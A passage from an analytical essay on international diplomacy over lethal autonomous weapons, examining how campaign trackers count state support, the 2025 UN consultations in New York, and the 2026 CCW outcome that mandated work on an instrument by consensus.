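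Group statements are harder to count. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, called for a legally binding instrument in March 2018. Stop Killer Robots (2019) noted the movement's 125 members but did not add them all to its list, and asked for national statements instead. This was sensible, since India, Belarus and North Korea belong to the movement and the tracker now lists all three as opponents. The team evidently gives a state's own position precedence over its bloc's. The African Group also called for a treaty in 2018, but Mali and Niger voted against the Assembly's first resolution in 2023.

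The team moves states when their positions change. France and Türkiye were among the eight opponents on the 2019 list but are not among the twelve the tracker has shown more recently. Belarus, Estonia, India, Japan, North Korea and Poland have been added since 2019. The total for supporters is less affected by such changes because it counts states that have expressed support since monitoring began, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A government that has lost interest without saying so would presumably still be counted.

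### Comparing the count with the votes

In April 2025 the tracker showed 129 states for a treaty, 12 against and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions. Four months earlier, 166 states had voted for the second resolution. If all 129 supporters voted yes, the other 37 yes votes came from states that the tracker did not count as treaty supporters. The number is higher if any supporters abstained or were absent.

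Of the twelve states that the tracker listed in 2025 as opponents of a treaty, seven had voted for the first resolution in November 2023 and three against it. Australia, Estonia, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States voted for it; Belarus, India and Russia voted against it; and Israel and North Korea abstained. The United States supported the text but said it did not want a parallel process.

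The count rose during the campaign's push in New York, but the resolutions were probably not the only cause. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted at least 90 supporters in May 2023, so the number appears to have grown by up to 39 in two years, to 129. In that time Caribbean states adopted their declaration and West African states endorsed negotiations in a communiqué in Freetown, and either text could have added several states at once. The count hardly changed after April 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gave it as 130 that August, although states had by then held the New York consultations and adopted a third resolution.

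Reports on the tracker are sometimes imprecise about what it measures. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) reported 127 supporters in January and described them as backing a ban, though many would accept the two-tier approach. The total was two lower than in April 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that two states had changed their minds, because Fleck's three categories add up to 192 countries and the April 2025 categories add up to 195.

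During 2026 the team gave more attention to a narrower count, of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text. That count rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 in early September 2026. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a legal instrument, so they are not a subset of the 130. Group statements probably explain much of the increase, since 26 countries joined the count in March, at a session where the African Group spoke for its members.

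Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, a majority of the 128. The campaign had pointed out in August that a majority can trigger negotiations even in the CCW. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Seventy supporters would be enough, but it is doubtful that they would be willing to use this route. In the joint statement that Brazil delivered in September, 47 countries promised to work with all delegations "towards a consensus outcome", which is hard to reconcile with proceeding without Russia's agreement.

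Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the November Review Conference ended without a firm commitment to rules. Midway through the conference, the campaign had announced another count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This is 32 fewer than the tracker's total, but the counts have different bases, so the gap does not necessarily mean that support fell. The tracker covers about 195 countries, including those outside the CCW, and accepts statements made in any forum over several years. The 98 is a count from the halfway point of one conference, held under a convention with 128 parties. If all 98 were parties, they would make up about three-quarters of the membership, a larger share than the tracker's two-thirds of all countries.

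A count of states also gives each government the same weight, unlike the Geneva talks. Automated Decision Research recorded which countries spoke most at the GGE's March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active, 13 supported a treaty, five had not declared a position and eight were opposed. Those eight make up about 4 per cent of the countries in the tracker but nearly a third of the most active group. Any one of them could block the outcome at the GGE.

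## What states said in the 2025 consultations, and what followed

The Assembly's resolutions led governments to explain their positions in more detail than votes and trackers show, first in written replies to the Secretary-General in 2024 and then at a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025.

### The Secretary-General's report

On 1 February 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked every member and observer state for its views on autonomous weapons. It also wrote to international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. That August, António Guterres released a report to the General Assembly summarising the states' replies.

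Counts of the replies differ. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) gives 91, of which 58 came from states, groups of states or international organisations. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that those 58 covered more than 73 countries. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) gives 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. The printed annexes contain only 75 replies, presumably because the UN posted those that arrived after 25 May on its website instead. Only 49 states sent their own reply, about a third of the number that voted for the resolution requesting the report.

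Automated Decision Research found clear support for negotiating a treaty in 35 of the 58 submissions, and support for some kind of prohibition or regulation in 47. Only 12 referred to the need to ban systems that target people, one of the two bans the campaign wants. These figures count submissions rather than states. Stop Killer Robots explained in *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report* that the 35 include submissions from groups and organisations, so some states are counted more than once. Costa Rica, for example, sent its own reply and joined two group submissions, one from 22 states and one from 14.

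In their replies, governments disagreed about existing law. Australia argued that humanitarian law does not expressly require humans to control a weapon, and opposed a standard of human control. Brazil argued in effect that the requirement is implicit, since without human control a commander cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Canada said it was unclear what gaps in existing law a treaty would fill. The campaign's case for new rules depends partly on Brazil being right, or on states agreeing to make the requirement explicit because Australia might be right.

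The replies on the choice of forum were less helpful to the campaign. Twenty-seven of the 58 described the CCW as the preferable or an appropriate place for the discussions, including some from treaty supporters such as Bulgaria and Chile, which wanted a new CCW protocol. Costa Rica asked for an open negotiating mandate within the UN, and Brazil wanted states to explore every avenue. Guterres wrote in his summary that "many States" considered the GGE the appropriate forum. He recorded the idea of opening negotiations in the Assembly only as a view that "was expressed", which suggests very few governments had proposed it.

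Guterres concluded that time was running out for preventive action and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026, but he did not ask the Assembly to negotiate one. He urged the CCW parties to complete the GGE's work quickly and other states to join them. He also encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the subject and suggested that states could hold informal consultations on his report. The Assembly took up that suggestion in resolution 79/62.

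### The meeting of May 2025

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, published the programme and many of the statements. Its director, Adedeji Ebo, opened and closed the meeting. After the opening speeches, delegates discussed a briefing by the chair of the GGE and then the Secretary-General's report. Five sessions followed on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and a final session covered regional conferences and other initiatives.

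All states could speak, as could international organisations, the Red Cross, scientists, companies and non-governmental organisations that had registered. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists four non-governmental groups ahead of Chile and the Netherlands in the technology session. The campaign had much better access than on the last nights of the Geneva sessions, although there was no text to negotiate in New York and so less reason to exclude anyone.

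The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, was also on the programme, presenting the 29 printed replies from the Red Cross and civil society. In *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, an account from a member of the coalition, Acheson (2025) lists the principles that van Rooijen found common to the replies, including the need for a treaty. Acheson treats these principles as evidence that the world wants a ban. That goes too far, because at least a dozen of the 29 replies came from the campaign or from groups that spoke as its members in New York, so their agreement with it is unsurprising.

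Ninety-six states attended, about half the UN's membership. Acheson describes them as participating actively, but Reaching Critical Will lists only 39 that spoke for themselves, including the Holy See, which is an observer. Another 16 did not speak individually but joined a group statement read by Australia. At least two dozen of those attending were outside the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), which does not name them. They made up more than a third of all states outside the convention, and their attendance is good evidence that some governments will come to a meeting in New York on a subject they have no vote on in Geneva. It is weaker evidence that they will take a large part in the meeting, though Kiribati did, speaking in three sessions.

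### Human rights, policing and bias

The New York meeting spent much more time than the GGE usually does on uses of these weapons outside war. Officials from the UN human rights office and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime gave briefings. Algeria argued that autonomous weapons challenge the right to life because they remove human judgement from decisions to use lethal force, and El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns. Malawi warned that algorithms could lead to killing based on skin colour, gender or race. According to Acheson, speakers also discussed police and border forces, and some proposed that a treaty should require states to help victims and repair environmental damage.

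Non-governmental groups added technical points. Amnesty International argued that biometric recognition and predictive software, which these weapons could use, are often inaccurate or biased. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned that generative AI produces false results that users cannot easily tell from accurate ones. Privacy International asked where the data used to identify targets would come from.

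At lunchtime on the first day, Austria's mission and the campaign held a side event on the same theme. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic presented their report *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which argues that autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, in peacetime as well as in war, and conflict with the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. Victims need someone to hold responsible in order to get a remedy, but an operator may not be criminally liable for a machine's unpredictable action, and its programmers are hard to sue. Austria, Costa Rica and other states also raised this gap in accountability in the main meeting.

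It is hard to tell how much the campaign shaped what states said. Its members had made these arguments for years, but so had the Red Cross and several governments. Austria had already written in its 2024 reply that a treaty should cover human rights law and international criminal law.

### Objections to a second forum

Most of the states and groups that spoke supported a treaty, according to Acheson. Opponents focused on the choice of forum. Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to a parallel track outside the GGE. In a joint statement, 21 states including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom warned that such a process "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). They cited the GGE's expertise, as several delegations had in 2023, and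 thought it offered the best chance of an outcome that every state could accept.

Not all of the 21 states opposed a treaty. Bulgaria joined the statement although it had asked for a protocol the year before, and Germany and Italy joined although they had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution. The group treated the consultations mainly as a chance to tell other governments about the GGE and invite them to join the CCW, which Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago had recently joined. Trinidad and Tobago had hosted the Caribbean conference in 2023, so regional meetings outside the CCW did not necessarily draw states away from it.

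Brazil and Egypt defended the wider discussion. Brazil complained that states now act as if consensus gave each of them a veto, even over agendas. Egypt said diplomacy had moved far more slowly than the technology, and asked whether states were pursuing a moving target with an outdated mandate.

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made the best case for patience. In a briefing published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the ambassador preferred a slower agreement "with everybody on board" to a quick one with little support among militarily significant states. But the argument depends on those states eventually agreeing to something worthwhile, and by then they had been discussing the subject in Geneva for 11 years.

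The list of speakers also explains why the meeting seemed so favourable to a treaty. China, India, Israel and the United States spoke only in the session on the GGE's work, and Russia spoke there and in the legal session. None of the 21 states in the joint statement spoke individually in the five sessions on substance, while Austria, El Salvador and Ireland spoke in all five. The sceptics evidently chose to defend the GGE and leave most of the discussion to others, so the long exchange on human rights is poor evidence that they had changed their views.

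The consultations had no power to negotiate or open negotiations, and a government could support a treaty there without committing to any text. Stop Killer Robots (2025) still called the meeting a turning point in its statement on the first day. Afterwards, in *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, the campaign asked states to meet again in New York and to adopt a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026. Amnesty International wanted the next resolution to establish the negotiations. Resolution 80/57 provided for neither new consultations nor negotiations.

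### Back in Geneva, 2025 and 2026

Before the consultations, diplomats hoped the meetings would put pressure on the military powers resisting regulation, according to *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Campaign groups saw the meetings as a test of whether states could narrow their differences before the GGE met again in September.

At the end of that September session, Brazil delivered a statement for 42 states, saying they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the chair's rolling text. Stop Killer Robots called this a crucial show of political will and pointed out that the group made up a third of the CCW's parties. The states committed themselves to more than they had in their New York speeches, because they named a text they would work from.

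Opponents showed no comparable shift. The United States told the First Committee that autumn that the GGE was the best forum, and praised its progress towards consensus. When in den Bosch briefed delegates in New York in October, states still disagreed about which weapons to prohibit and whether the rules should be legal or political, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025).

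The GGE finished its work on 5 September 2026, when the 128 parties agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group had not got this far in 2022 or 2023. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But the parties left it to the Review Conference in November to decide what to do with the text.

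On the first day of that conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and states worked informally all week. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after spending hours on a few words. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), another Reuters story, reported that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules within a short time and that Russia, the United States and Israel had opposed them.

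The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" and had refused the word "negotiate" (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The parties could still adopt it as a binding protocol, but Løvold expects any attempt to do so to be vulnerable to further delay.

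The result is a small advance on earlier mandates. The parties told the GGE to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023. Now they have agreed to work on the instrument itself. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it disappointing but thought it "could have been much worse". The diplomat's assessment seems closer to the truth, because the parties did not settle the instrument's content or legal status.

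Van Rooijen said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. The three main opponents did not all give the same reasons. The Pentagon told Reuters in 2025 that it was not convinced existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones. Israel's mission in Geneva said it supported multilateral discussions, but Israel opposed a second forum and binding rules. Russia went furthest, using procedural moves as well as arguments to weaken the result.

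### Whether New York influenced Geneva

None of these sources says that the New York consultations led to the 42-state statement or the 2026 outcomes. Even the campaign, which had the most to gain from claiming a connection, lists the May meeting and the September statement one after the other in its timeline without linking them.

The GGE's timetable is enough to explain most of what happened. Its 2023 mandate asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible and to report to the Review Conference in 2026 at the latest. The 42 states based their offer on a text that delegates had been revising in Geneva since before the consultations, and they might well have made the same offer without the meetings in New York.

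In den Bosch came closest to describing an influence, telling the consultations that meetings outside the GGE broaden the international discussion by taking up subjects that the group's narrow mandate and few meeting days leave out. But the remark concerned the wider debate, not the GGE's draft. Bias in the weapons' software, a prominent concern in New York, already appeared among the measures the ambassador presented that morning, so it had reached the draft by another route.

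The Secretary-General's report is a slightly better candidate, since Guterres had offered it as a reference for the GGE. According to a United Nations record of a 2024 discussion, many delegations welcomed the report, and there was also wide support for the GGE's central role. Governments could therefore value the Assembly's work without wanting to move the talks out of the GGE.

An indirect effect is still plausible. Preparing for the consultations may have led some governments to settle their positions, and hearing so many others support a treaty may have made it easier for them to join a statement in Geneva. The evidence would be stronger if a delegation cited the New York discussion as its reason for joining, or if proposals on policing and human rights appeared in the GGE's text after May 2025. The largest known increase in states ready to negotiate came only at the GGE's March 2026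 session, ten months after the consultations.
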